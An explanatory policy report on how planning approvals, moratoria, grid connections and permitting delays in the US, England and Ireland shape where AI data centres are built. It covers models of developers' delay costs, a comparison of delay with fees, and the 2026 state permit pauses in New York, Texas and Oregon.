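# Using planning approvals and permitting delay to steer where AI data centres are built

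## The permissions an AI data centre needs and who grants them

An AI data centre is a building or campus full of the specialised computers that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence systems. The industry measures a site's size by the most electrical power it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). In the United States, England and Ireland, a developer needs permission from several public bodies, and an agreement with an electricity network, before a large site can open. Governments have begun to use those permissions to influence where data centres are built, by withholding them, attaching conditions, rationing them, or granting them sooner in some places than in others. Approval friction is the time, cost and uncertainty of getting permission to build or operate.

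New sites are very large. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that the biggest site operating in November 2026, Amazon's campus for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, has a capacity of about 1,037 MW. San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. These estimates count only the computers; cooling and other overheads add roughly a fifth to two-fifths at peak. All the United Kingdom's data centres together total about 2,000 MW, according to *Data centres* by the parliamentary researchers Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026).

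Ma (2026), in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*, reviews the literature on site selection and finds that power and grid capacity are the dominant constraint. Fibre-optic links come close behind, and developers also weigh water, land cost, tax incentives and quick permitting. The campuses need a lot of land, and Epoch AI (2025) expected the largest to soon cover a fifth of the area of Manhattan. Quick permitting matters because getting permission can now take longer than building. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports, from satellite images and permit records, that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

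### From land option to operation

Suppose a developer plans a 500 MW data centre on farmland near a high-voltage line. It starts with an option, a contract that gives it the right to buy or lease the land later, so it doesn't have to pay in full for a site that may fail. It then files several separate applications. The Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026) is subtitled "No single agency approves a data center", which is also true well beyond Utah.

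| Step | United States | England | Ireland | Kind of decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning or planning permission | City or county | Local council, or a minister on the national route | Local council, then An Coimisiún Pleanála on appeal | By-right or discretionary in the US; discretionary in England and Ireland |
| Environmental review | State or local body under state law; a federal agency only for federal land, money or permits | Whoever handles the planning application | Council or An Coimisiún Pleanála | Informs the other decisions |
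| Air permit | State or district air regulator | Environment Agency | Environmental Protection Agency | Technical standards, with some judgement |
| Water and sewerage | Local utility; the state for a private supply or discharge | Water company; Environment Agency for a private supply or discharge | Uisce Éireann, the national water utility | Mostly technical |
| Grid connection | Electric utility, sometimes with a state commission | National Energy System Operator and the network company | EirGrid or ESB Networks, under the energy regulator's policy | Published terms, subject to capacity |
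| Building permit | City or county | Council or a registered private approver | Local building control authority | By-right if the plans meet the code |

American developers usually take these steps in a somewhat different order: environmental review and land-use approval, then grid and water connections, then the building permit, then the air permit for backup generators. Ungovr's *United States*, a legal reference guide, gives this sequence and notes that no federal statute sets out a permit specifically for data centres. The local land-use decision is usually the most important.

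American cities and counties divide their land into zones and list the uses allowed in each. If a zone's list includes data centres, development may be by-right, meaning that staff check the plans against written rules and must approve them if they comply. The AI Now Institute's *Establish Conditional Use Permits*, a guide for campaigners and local officials, objects that by-right status prevents a local government from attaching conditions. If the zone does not allow data centres, the developer asks elected officials to rezone the land or grant a special permit. This approval is discretionary, because the officials may refuse or bargain over terms.

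Until 18 March 2025, staff in Loudoun County, Virginia, approved by-right data centre applications through a site-plan process. A 7–2 vote that day ended by-right approval in the affected zones. Developers there then needed a special exception, which involved staff review and public hearings before both the planning commission and the elected board, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' *Loudoun County Eliminates By-Right Use for Data Centers, Increasing Development Hurdles*. Texas counties, by contrast, generally lack zoning power. When Hill County adopted a moratorium anyway, a developer sued for $100 million, and the county rescinded the moratorium two weeks after adopting it, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*.

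Maryland is one example of how long the American steps take. Rodgers Consulting's *General Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026) allows 12 to 24 months for rezoning and 12 to 18 for the preliminary plan, which covers matters like subdivision, roads and utilities. The site plan takes 6 to 9 months and the detailed engineering plans another 6 to 9. A grading permit, for moving earth, takes 2 to 3 months and a building permit 1 to 2. Done one after another, these steps take 39 to 65 months, or 27 to 41 if the land already has the right zoning. Some stages overlap in practice, so these totals probably overstate the time needed.

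In England, the council weighs each application against its local plan and national policy, and considers appearance, traffic, energy, flood risk and noise, according to the law firm Travers Smith's *Planning Data Centres in the UK*. National policy now requires councils to give substantial weight to the country's need for data centres. Councils have a statutory 13 weeks to decide a major application. In the first quarter of 2026, they met that limit for 19% of major applications of all kinds, but decided 91% within either 13 weeks or a longer period agreed with the applicant, according to *Planning applications in England* (2026). Contested data centres take much longer. The engineering consultancy Hoare Lea found an average delay of 490 days, though across only 33 disputed applications, as Alsop (2026) reports in *Inadequate community engagement is slowing down data centre planning permission*.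 A developer that is refused permission can appeal to the Planning Inspectorate, a government agency. Its median time from validating a case to deciding it was 19.1 weeks over the year to mid-2026, according to its chief operating officer, Warth (2026), in *The planning marathon*.

Since January 2026 the developer of a large English site can instead ask a minister to treat it as nationally significant infrastructure. The Planning Inspectorate then examines the application and the minister decides. Travers Smith recommends this route for its speed and certainty, with about six months for the examination and three more for a decision. This excludes the pre-application stage, which took a mean of 2.58 years for the four projects that completed it in early 2026, across all types of infrastructure, according to the Planning Inspectorate (2026). That sample is small, but the means for 2024 and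 2025, with 19 projects each, also exceeded two years. The route is still new for data centres, and the government is consulting until 8 January 2027 on the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026).

Developers in Ireland face a council decision, a possible appeal, and then perhaps the courts. Amazon's developer applied in December 2022 to build three data centres in north Dublin, with a combined load of 73 MW. The council granted permission in September 2023, but the final grant came in December 2025 (The Irish Times, *Amazon secures permission to build three data centres in North Dublin*, 2025). A 200 MW project at Ennis, in the west, won permission from the national planning body in April 2024 but could not start until the High Court dismissed its opponents' case in March 2026. Lynch (2026) counts almost six years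 of legal challenges in all.

Environmental review has no standard length because it lasts as long as the studies behind it. In England and Ireland, it is part of the planning decision. Most private projects on private land in the United States do not go through federal review, but some states have their own reviews. In Minnesota, agencies may read permit applications while the review is under way but will not issue the permits until it ends, according to the state's *Minnesota Data Center Regulatory Guide*.

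The 500 MW project also needs an air permit for its large fleet of backup generators. Utah allows at least 30 days for public comment on a draft air approval, and if the regulator requires monitoring at the site before construction, that can add about a year. Ireland requires an industrial emissions licence once the generators' combined heat input reaches 50 MW (Ungovr, *Ireland*, 2026), a threshold this project would exceed many times over. Water approval is simpler if the site connects to an existing public supply. A developer that wants its own water rights in Utah must apply to the state and wait through a 20-day protest period.

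The network company studies whether its lines, substations and power supply can carry the new load, then offers a contract for the grid connection. If the network lacks the power, the developer cannot get it, even if its application meets the rules. Clark and colleagues say that permission to connect in Britain can take years. The Developer's *Government scraps public consultation on data centres and major infrastructure projects*, in the trade press, gives an average wait of 8 to 10 years. In Ireland, this step comes first. Planning and grid authorities can also dispute who should judge capacity. The Journal reported that the developer EdgeConneX argued South Dublin County Council had no remit to decide whether the national grid had room for its campus, because the grid operator EirGrid had already agreed to connect it.

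Building permits come late in most American projects, and inspectors must pass the finished building before anyone occupies it. In Ireland, building control runs alongside planning. Because many steps overlap, the slowest one sets the opening date. For this project, the slowest step is probably the grid connection or, on land that needs rezoning, the political decision.

### Vested rights

Local rules often change while a project is under way. Once a project has advanced far enough, its developer has vested rights, and officials must judge the project under the old rules even if they have since adopted stricter ones. This is meant to prevent a developer who has spent money relying on a permission from losing that permission to a later vote.

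American states differ on what a developer needs before its project is protected from later rule changes. Some require only a complete permit application, some require an issued permit, and others require an approval plus substantial spending in good faith, according to the law firm Vorys' *As Governments Move to Pause Data Center Development, Legal Challenges Are Likely*. In Chatham County, North Carolina, the company ECO TIP West is suing over a moratorium that applies to its planned 750 MW site. WilmerHale reports that the company claims to have spent more than $11 million relying on a county permit that described the data centre as a use allowed by right.

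Councils often exempt more projects from new rules than the law requires. Miklian's *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026) reports that Birmingham, Alabama, paused applications filed after 3 March 2026 for sites of 20 MW or more, but left two projects already in permitting under the old rules. Loudoun County exempted 24 pending applications when it changed its zoning, by one county supervisor's count in Virginia Business. Neighbouring Prince William County proposed a narrower exemption in March 2026. With minor exceptions, only projects that already meet Virginia's statutory test would keep their by-right status, according to the law firm Venable's client alert *Prince William County Moves to Eliminate By-Right Data Center Development* (2026).

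A council can also apply a moratorium to projects already awaiting approval. Oldham County, Kentucky, removed an exemption for pending applications from its draft moratorium, and a developer that had already applied to build a 100 MW site gave up on building there, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

In England and Ireland, planning permission has much the same effect as a vested right. A later change of policy does not cancel it, and an English council that revokes permission generally has to pay compensation.

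The protection covers only the permissions a project already holds. A developer may have secure zoning but still need an air permit. New York's pause of July 2026 could apply to state environmental applications that were still pending or incomplete on the day the governor signed the order, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause Under Executive Order*. An official who wants to influence projects already in development therefore has to find a step they have not finished. Late in the process, that is more likely to be a state permit or a grid connection than zoning.

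### Five tools

Officials have five main ways to use these decisions:

- A ban closes a place to data centres permanently, as when a city strikes them from the uses allowed in every zone. More than 100 American local governments had enacted outright bans or restrictions by August 2026, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026).
- A moratorium, or pause, stops officials from accepting or deciding applications for a limited time. New York is holding back certain discretionary environmental approvals for sites of 50 MW or more while it studies their effects.
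- A conditional permit holds only if the developer meets stated requirements. An Coimisiún Pleanála approved one Irish data centre on condition that the developer sign a contract for renewable power before operations began.
- Capacity allocation sets a total amount of data-centre power and selects who may build it. Singapore has made developers compete for a limited quantity.
- A faster route rewards preferred places. Britain promises quicker grid connections in its AI Growth Zones, areas that can support data centres of more than 500 MW.

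### Slowing construction and steering it

Slowing makes projects open later wherever they are built, while steering changes where they open. Steering depends on differences in friction between places. If every county in a country added a year to its approvals, the 500 MW project would open a year late, but its developer would rank the candidate sites just as before. If one county added a year and a neighbour with equally good land and power did not, the project would probably move, which is called displacement, and might lose little time. If no other site had the power, the extra year would slow the project without steering it.

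The same tool can have different effects at different levels of government. A county pause mostly shifts construction elsewhere. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026 would halt new data-centre construction across the United States until Congress passes safeguards against the dangers of AI. This would slow building nationally and might push some of it abroad. A faster route steers construction without deliberately adding obstacles, although it can still disadvantage other users. The Developer raises the possibility that giving data centres priority in the British grid queue will delay electricity for new housing.

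The effect a government should want depends on its aim. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), a voluntary set of tests for developers in Britain, covers electricity bills, local communities, the environment, jobs and security. Elsewhere officials also cite grid reliability, water and the loss of land. Noise and the loss of land are local problems, so a county can avoid them by refusing a site, though it may pass them to a neighbour. Water problems depend on the river basin or aquifer, so moving a project within the same basin changes little. Grid reliability and household bills depend on the electricity network. If a zoning refusal moves the 500 MW project ten miles and it connects to the same strained network, the refusal does almost nothing for either, and terms on the grid connection would work better. A government that wants growth in poorer regions needs to offer faster approval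 there, because a refusal in a crowded area gives a developer no particular reason to choose a poor one. The security of AI depends largely on who can enter the building, how well the operator guards its models and what it trains there. A condition on how the site operates could address these risks, whereas a zoning refusal would only move them to another site.

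## What delay costs a developer and when it moves a project

A pause moves a project only if waiting costs the developer more than leaving. Both costs change as the project advances. A pause that drives away a developer with an option on a field may cost one with a finished building billions of dollars without moving the project.

### What a month costs

While a project is delayed, the developer pays interest on the money it has already committed, or forgoes the return its own cash could have earned elsewhere. It also starts earning later, and any chips it has already bought lose value while they sit idle.

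The financing cost of a delay depends mostly on when it happens. Suppose a developer has committed $40 billion to a 1 GW campus and its cost of capital, the return its lenders and shareholders require, is 10% a year. Each month of delay then costs about $333 million in financing alone. If the developer has committed only 5% of the $40 billion, for land, studies and deposits, a month costs about $17 million.

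Recent estimates put the full price of a gigawatt of AI data centre capacity somewhat above $40 billion. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells industry data to investors, uses about $50 billion. The manufacturer Foxconn expects sites with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips to cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. In roughly the same proportions, a $50 billion campus would include $35 billion of hardware and $15 billion of everything else.

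Earnings are harder to estimate. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Microsoft earns about $14 billion per gigawatt each year from the capacity it supplies to OpenAI. Epoch AI converts capital spending into a yearly cost, covering both wear and the return on capital, by multiplying spending on servers by 0.24 and on buildings by 0.13. For the $50 billion campus, this cost is about $10.4 billion a year, and electricity adds about $0.6 billion at Epoch AI's prices and usage rates. Before smaller running costs, that leaves the owner a profit of about $3 billion a year. An owner that will run the site for decades, replacing the chips every few years, loses roughly one year of that profit by opening a year late.

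Until the chips arrive, the developer loses its profit plus the finance charge on the money it has committed. Once they are installed, it loses the rent, less the cost of the electricity it doesn't use. Adding the whole lost rent to the finance charge would count finance twice, because the rent already has to cover it.

| State of the 1 GW project when the delay begins | Committed | Finance charge per month | Total cost, 3 months | 12 months | 24 months |
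|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land, studies and deposits only | $2.5bn | $21m | $0.8bn | $3.3bn | $6.5bn |
| Buildings and power equipment in place, no chips | $15bn | $125m | $1.1bn | $4.5bn | $9.0bn |
| Chips installed but idle | $50bn | $417m | $3.4bn | $13.4bn | $26.8bn |

These calculations use simple interest at 10%, and the profit figure could be badly wrong. Epoch AI's estimate of a gigawatt's yearly cost rises by about half if chips last only three years, which would eliminate the profit. But near-term capacity is so scarce that it commands prices of up to $50 billion per gigawatt-year, according to Ontiveros and colleagues. At that price, a lost year would cost an early-stage developer about $39 billion in profit, though such prices are unlikely to last for the life of a site.

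*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses a more detailed model of a 100 MW American site, with a 6% cost of capital after inflation. A delay of three months costs the site $178 million, six months $353 million, a year $543 million and eighteen months $877 million. Most costs grow in proportion to size, so a year's delay would cost a 1 GW site about $5.4 billion, a little more than the middle row of the table. The loss from a year's delay is about 5.5% of the site's value, almost exactly the loss from postponing every payment and receipt by a year at a 6% discount rate. The figure therefore leaves out idle chips and customers lost to rivals.

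Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so idle chips are rare for now. They could become more common as operators sign longer contracts with fixed delivery dates. Few owners would incur the two-year loss in the bottom row, since they could move the chips to another building with power.

The chips' loss of value is less certain than it was. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, describes a 2026 recovery in rents for older chips, which analysts had expected to fall steeply. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* finds that the median hourly rent for chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026, while the median for chips released before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06. An owner whose chips sit idle during a shortage loses the rent for those months but may not lose much resale value.

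The company that applies for permission often has less to lose from a delay than the AI company that will rent the capacity. A landlord that owns the building but no chips forgoes about $150 million a month in lease payments for each gigawatt delayed, or $1.8 billion a year, according to *Confronting the Datacenter Delay Dilemma*, by Occam Edge, a firm that sells forecasts of such delays. The tenant could lose much more. In a simulation by Ontiveros and colleagues, OpenAI or Anthropic earns more than $100 billion a year by selling access to its models from one gigawatt of recent Nvidia chips. Actual revenue is far lower, partly because the companies also use capacity for training. *OpenAI vs Anthropic* divides their annualised revenue in April 2026 by their 2025 capacity and gets about $21 billion per gigawatt for Anthropic and $12–13 billion for OpenAI. Those figures are still several times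 the landlord's lease payments, so a tenant has more reason than its landlord to leave a slow site, and it can leave by signing with another landlord.

### When a developer leaves

Suppose the developer has started at site A and could start again at site B. It should leave when

*c* × (*D*A − *D*B) > *X* + *S*

Here *c* is the cost of a month's delay, and *D*A and *D*B are the months left until opening at each site, with *D*B including the time to start afresh. *X* is the extra cost of building and running the project at B. *S* is the money the developer has spent at A that it cannot recover and would have to spend again at B. A delay that applies equally at both sites cancels out.

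The early-stage project in the table loses about $270 million for each month of delay. Suppose B costs $500 million more than A and the developer would have to repeat $250 million of studies and deposits. It would then move to B if it expected A to open about three months later than B. Now suppose the same developer has already put up its buildings at A and would lose $10 billion by abandoning them. Each month of delay now costs it $375 million, but moving would save money only if A opened more than 28 months after B. Because nothing has been built at B yet, the delay at A would have to be very long.

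A pause therefore has the most influence on where data centres are built while developers are still choosing land. Once a developer has vested rights, officials can delay only the late steps, when the project is least likely to move and each month of delay costs the developer the most.

*D*A also has to be the delay to opening, which may be shorter than the pause. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Capital alone no longer clears a site’*, reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that the wait for a grid connection is five to seven years in some American regions. A one-year zoning pause there may not change the opening date. An industry operator told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that developers usually seek permits at several sites in parallel, and that getting energy holds them up more than permitting does.

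The same model can compare delay with other differences between sites. For the 100 MW site, losing typical state tax incentives costs $338 million, about as much as a six-month delay. Doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million, less than a one-year delay, so a site with power at twice the price can still be the better choice if it opens a year sooner. A state that wants fewer data centres could repeal its tax breaks, which would deter developers about as much as a six-month delay and let the state keep the revenue.

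Sites in different countries are close enough in value that a modest delay can change their order. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank the United States second of ten countries, but an extra year of delay drops it to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. They calculated these values rather than observing developers move, and they have moderate-to-low confidence in their timelines outside the United States. They also count time only from project approval, so the comparison mostly leaves out differences in planning systems.

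Developers sometimes choose to open later. The builders of a 2.67 GW campus in West Texas delayed its first power from 2027 to 2028 so that the engineering could meet Microsoft's demand for 99.999% reliability, according to Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026). They presumably judged that later outages would cost more than a year's delay.

A developer can also avoid a rule without building far away. Elon Musk's SpaceX put the gas plant for its Memphis computers about a kilometre away, across a state border, to avoid permitting, according to Ontiveros and colleagues. By July 2026 the plant had grown to more than 1,200 MW. Other developers can change a project's size instead of its location. Lichtenberg reports that Morgan Stanley sees a case for keeping projects below regulatory thresholds, such as 50 MW in New York and a proposed 100 MW in Delaware.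 Officials who set a threshold should expect some applications just under it.

### Delay with no known end

Developers often don't know how long a delay will last. Gabriel and Kung, two economists, modelled what this does to housing. In their model, if a builder spends *k* a year until completion, then sells for *p*, and discounts future money at rate *r*, a project that takes *x* years is worth

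(*p* + *k*/*r*)e^(−*rx*) − *k*/*r*

today. They then subtract a penalty for variation in *x*, because they assume that builders dislike risk. Using records of 2,677 apartment projects in Los Angeles, Gabriel and Kung (2024), in *Development Approval Timelines, Approval Uncertainty, and New Housing Supply*, estimate that cutting both the length and the uncertainty of approval by 25% would have raised the rate of housing production by 11.9%, simply because projects already started would have finished sooner. Counting the new projects that faster approval would attract, the gain is 33.0%.

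The assumption that developers dislike risk matters a great deal here. Without it, an uncertain delay reduces the value of sale proceeds slightly less than a certain delay of the same average length, so discounting alone gives a developer no reason to fear an unknown end date. At a 10% discount rate, proceeds that arrive a year late keep 90.5% of their value, while proceeds with an even chance of arriving on time or two years late keep 90.9% on average.

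The reason is that the developer must commit to purchases before it knows when the pause will end. Suppose a project needs $5 billion of transformers and other equipment that take 12 months to arrive. If the pause will last exactly 12 months, the developer can order now and the equipment will arrive as the pause ends. If the pause will instead last either 6 or 18 months, with equal odds, the average is the same, but the developer is worse off. An early end gains it nothing, because the equipment hasn't arrived. A late end leaves the equipment idle for six months and costs about $1.75 billion in profit and finance, at the rates used above. The uncertainty therefore costs about $0.9 billion on average. If the developer waits for the pause to end before ordering, it opens on average a year later than it would with the fixed pause, and loses $3 billion.

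Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, notes that in most investments the firm cannot get its money back but can delay spending while it waits for news. Investing now gives up the chance to decide with better information, and the firm should count that as a cost. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that for reasonable assumptions a firm may do best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. At that threshold, a developer would hold off on building a data centre expected to return one and a half times its cost, even though it would pass an ordinary test of profitability. Majd and Pindyck modelled projects built in stages and found that uncertainty discourages investment more when the owner can stop between outlays.

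An undecided policy can therefore delay investment that would go ahead under either outcome. Stokey's *Wait-and-See* (2016) models firms that expect a single change in tax policy but don't know what it will be. They stop investing until the government decides, then carry out the postponed projects in a burst. A pause on data centres could likewise end in a rush of applications.

Whether a developer waits or leaves depends partly on its rivals. Postponing makes sense if news will come fairly soon and no competitor can take the project in the meantime, as Stokey (2013) explains in *Investment options*. Data-centre developers often can't meet the second condition, because their tenants can go elsewhere. They may keep a cheap option on land at the delayed site and spend most of their money at another. A county that wants the project to leave would do better to announce a long pause with a fixed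 end, since an open-ended one gives the developer a reason to hold on. When Texas began an audit of pending grid connections in August 2026, for example, developers had to guess how long the delay would last.

Delays can also accumulate without anyone announcing them. STACK Infrastructure is building a campus for Oracle in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, with its own gas-fired power. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, reconstruct its delays from official filings. In March 2026, after receiving about 7,155 comments, the state environment department postponed its air-permit decision from April to July and ordered a public hearing. In April Oracle withdrew its application for gas turbines and applied to use cleaner fuel cells instead. The fuel cells still needed a new pipeline, which the state land office had refused to let cross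 state land, and in May the federal energy regulator opened a full review. Oracle told investors in June to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the first power in 2029.

### Delay compared with a fee

Officials could deter the same projects with a charge. By the estimates in the table, a charge of $3.3 billion would cost the developer of the early-stage 1 GW project about as much as a year's delay. The public could spend the money from a charge, but it gets nothing from a delay, and part of the developer's loss goes on idle equipment and repeated paperwork that benefit nobody. Society loses less from a delay than the developer does, however, because rival data centres serve some of the developer's customers and earn part of the profit it misses.

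Landowners in Los Angeles can obtain the permits for a building and then sell the land and permits together. Soltas and Gruber (2026), in *How Costly Is Permitting in Housing Development?*, compared the prices of the same plots with and without permits, and found that developers pay 50% more for approved vacant land, or $48 per square foot. They attribute much of the premium to waiting time, and the rest to the effort of getting through the process. In effect, developers already pay a large fee to landowners, rather than to the city, to avoid delay.

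A cap is sometimes safer than a fee. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares the two when the regulator doesn't know what it costs firms to comply. A fee works better if the harm from each extra unit stays roughly constant while firms' costs of cutting back climb steeply, and a cap works better if that harm climbs steeply, as when a grid or an aquifer nears its limit. In that case, a fee set slightly too low could let through more than the system can bear. Delay raises no revenue, and officials can't predict how many megawatts will come because they don't know which developers will wait.

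Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982) that welfare programmes can benefit from making applicants queue or fill in tedious forms, which they called ordeals. An ordeal can help if it is less of a burden for the people the government wants to reach than for others, because the others then drop out by themselves. Planning delay tends to have the opposite effect. A speculator with a cheap land option and no tenant can wait for years at little cost, while a developer with finance, equipment orders and a customer loses hundreds of millions of dollars a month.

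An upfront payment is a better way to separate serious applicants from speculative ones. In April 2026, Texas's grid operator was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large users, nearly five times the state's record demand. A state law, Senate Bill 6, requires applicants to show control of their site and pay at least $100,000 for a study. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that speculative filings then began to slow. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that developers drop two-thirds of data-centre power requests when they have to pay. This figure is hearsay, but it is consistent with the slowdown in Texas.

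Local governments still use delay, partly because it needs less legal authority than a charge or a tax. American courts require charges attached to a building permit to have some relation to the project's own effects, and a county usually needs the state's permission to levy a new tax, but a short pause often needs only a vote. Governments that can speed up a project could also offer faster approval in exchange for concessions. Saving a year is worth about $543 million to the owner of a 100 MW site, so officials could ask for a great deal, such as new power supply or payments towards the grid.

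### Waiting in order to learn

Delay is best justified when officials will soon know more and cannot undo what they approve. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that even a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk should hold back some development that looks worthwhile on average, because leaving the land alone keeps both choices open. Economists call the value of this flexibility quasi-option value.

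Suppose a data centre would bring a county $100 million in benefits, with equal odds of doing $180 million of damage to the groundwater or none. Approving it now would gain the county $10 million on average. If the county waits a year for a study that will show whether the damage would occur, the benefit falls to $90 million, but the county can refuse the project if the study finds damage. Waiting is then worth half of $90 million, or $45 million, on average. If the study would not reveal anything, the project would be worth nothing on average after the wait, and the county would have lost $10 million by delaying.

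So a pause should come with a study that can finish in time and could change the decision. Officials should also count the developer's loss from waiting, which the county's calculation leaves out. For an early-stage gigawatt, that loss is about $3.3 billion a year. If the study had a one-in-ten chance of preventing a harmful project, the harm would have to exceed about $33 billion to outweigh a year's loss, and few local harms are that large. The county could instead run the study while it processes the application, or approve one building first and measure its noise and water use before deciding on the rest.

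Waiting can also be hard to reverse. Arrow and Fisher's argument depends on the developer still being there when the study ends. If the developer has gone to B by then, the county has lost the project even if the study clears it. This risk matters less to a national government, which may keep the project elsewhere in the country, or to a county with a power supply that developers cannot find anywhere else.

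The same reasoning gives officials a motive to leave the end date open. *Commitment as investment under uncertainty* treats a government's promise as an irreversible investment. A government that commits itself gives up the chance to respond to events, and that chance is worth more when the government is more uncertain. But an open date also costs developers the most. A council could fix the date and state in advance which findings would justify an extension.

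### Who can afford to wait

Delay hurts firms with several sites least. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe how the largest technology companies hold land in many places and often withdraw a proposal before a public vote, then file again somewhere friendlier. In the formula, such a firm has a small *S* and a short *D*B, because it has already started work at B. This makes it the easiest kind of developer to steer, while a developer with only one site is the hardest because it can only wait or give up.

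Developers with cheap financing can also withstand delay better. The largest companies pay for much of their building out of profits, while smaller ones often have to arrange loans before they start. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that a delay can force these borrowers and their lenders to renegotiate or abandon a deal. Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled* gives the yearly return on a 60 MW site as 17.1% if it opens on time, 12.6% if it is three months late and 8.8% if it is six months late. A late start alone would not normally reduce returns this much, so the calculation probably includes penalties or heavy debt. Microsoft, by contrast, has spent about six years seeking permits for a 100 MW site in San Jose that it has still not built, according to Occam Edge.

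Rich firms can also pay to keep their place in other queues. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that makers of on-site power equipment now commonly ask for 10–15% in advance to reserve a production slot. This shuts out buyers with less capital. A firm that can bring its own power avoids much of the wait for the grid. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that such projects in the United States take 18 months to start operating, compared with 30 months for those that rely on the grid. However, the New Mexico campus shows that on-site power brings its own permitting delays.

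Smaller sites also have some protection from opposition. Lichtenberg reports that Morgan Stanley expects less opposition to Equinix and Digital Realty, which rent space to many customers in facilities that average 5 to 10 MW. But these facilities cannot replace a gigawatt campus for training the largest models, so a size threshold favours a different kind of business as well as a different kind of firm.

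People who already hold permission also gain from delay. In Los Angeles, Soltas and Gruber found that specialised investors buy raw land, get it approved and resell it to developers who don't want to wait. Companies such as Lancium and Cloverleaf now run a similar trade in data-centre land, selling or leasing sites that have a grid connection or will soon have one. When a county stops taking applications, the sites it has already approved become scarcer and their owners can charge more. Many councils exempt those owners from a pause, which may give them a large gain.

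## Pausing state permits: New York, Texas and Oregon in 2026

Between July and October 2026, the governors of New York, Texas and Oregon each told state agencies to temporarily stop approving data centres. Many counties and cities already had their own pauses, but a developer can avoid a county's pause by building in another county. State permits are required anywhere in the state, so under a state pause the developer must wait, go to another state, or find a way to build without the permit.

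### Six design choices

Whoever drafts a pause has to settle six things:

- Which permission to hold. A pause delays only projects that still need the permission and cannot open without it. Holding air permits catches nearly every large site, because of its backup generators, and misses many small ones.
- How large a site must be. A low threshold ties up small sites that put little strain on the grid, while a high one invites projects just beneath it.
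- What happens to pending applications. Protection can begin when a developer files, when officials accept the application as complete, when they issue the permit or when construction starts. The later it begins, the more projects the pause catches, and the more money some of them have already committed.
- Whom to exempt. Hospitals, universities and factories run data centres too, and a broad definition would catch them.
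- What ends the pause. A date lets developers plan. A finished study ties the pause to its purpose, but whoever writes the study then controls how long the pause lasts.
- What officials do meanwhile. Someone has to produce a study, a rule or a bill in time to use it, or the pause will end with officials knowing no more than when it began.

The three states chose differently on most of these.

| Choice | New York | Texas | Oregon |
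|---|---|---|---|
| Permission held | Discretionary permits from the state environment department | Grid connections from 3 August; environmental permits from 21 September | Use or purchase of state land from 8 September; air and water pollution permits from 9 October |
| Size threshold | 50 MW | None stated | None stated |
| Pending applications | Held unless the department had found them complete before 14 July | Held at any stage; the regulator also suspended permits it had issued after the order | Held if not yet approved |
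| Exemptions | Sites mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care | Sites already operating | None stated; expansions count as well as new sites |
| What ends it | A finished statewide environmental study, in about a year | The end of the grid operator's review; environmental permits resumed in mid-November | 1 July 2027 |
| Work meanwhile | The study, guidance on community benefits, plans for sharing grid costs | An audit of each project's power, water, tax breaks, owners and effects on neighbours | An advisory committee's recommendations, then bills for the 2027 legislature |

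### New York

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on 14 July. It covers the construction or expansion of data centres that use, or could use, 50 MW or more, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). The state's Department of Environmental Conservation cannot decide on discretionary permits for these projects until the Department of Public Service finishes a generic environmental impact statement. The statement must assess data centres as a class, rather than a single project, and cover energy, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. Nearly 12 GW of data centres were waiting for a grid connection in New York in May 2026, and more than 8 GW of that had joined the queue in 2025.

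The order does not pause local permits. The developer of a 500 MW campus can still apply for zoning, take options on land and wait in the grid queue while the state studies the industry, so the pause may not delay the campus's opening.

The pause covers pending applications unless the department had found them complete before 14 July. Under New York's rules, an application for a project with significant environmental effects isn't complete until officials have accepted a draft of the project's own impact statement, so a developer may spend a year or more on studies and still have an incomplete application. The cut-off makes legal sense because state law gives the department a deadline for deciding an application once it is complete, and a governor cannot waive a statute by order.

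Hochul expects the pause to last about a year, but the law firm Foley & Lardner notes that the order contains no fixed deadline. In *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026), Beveridge & Diamond reads the order as barring environmental reviews of individual projects during the pause, so some of those reviews will start only after it ends, delaying permits further. The generic study could shorten these reviews, because New York lets later projects rely on a generic statement for questions already settled there.

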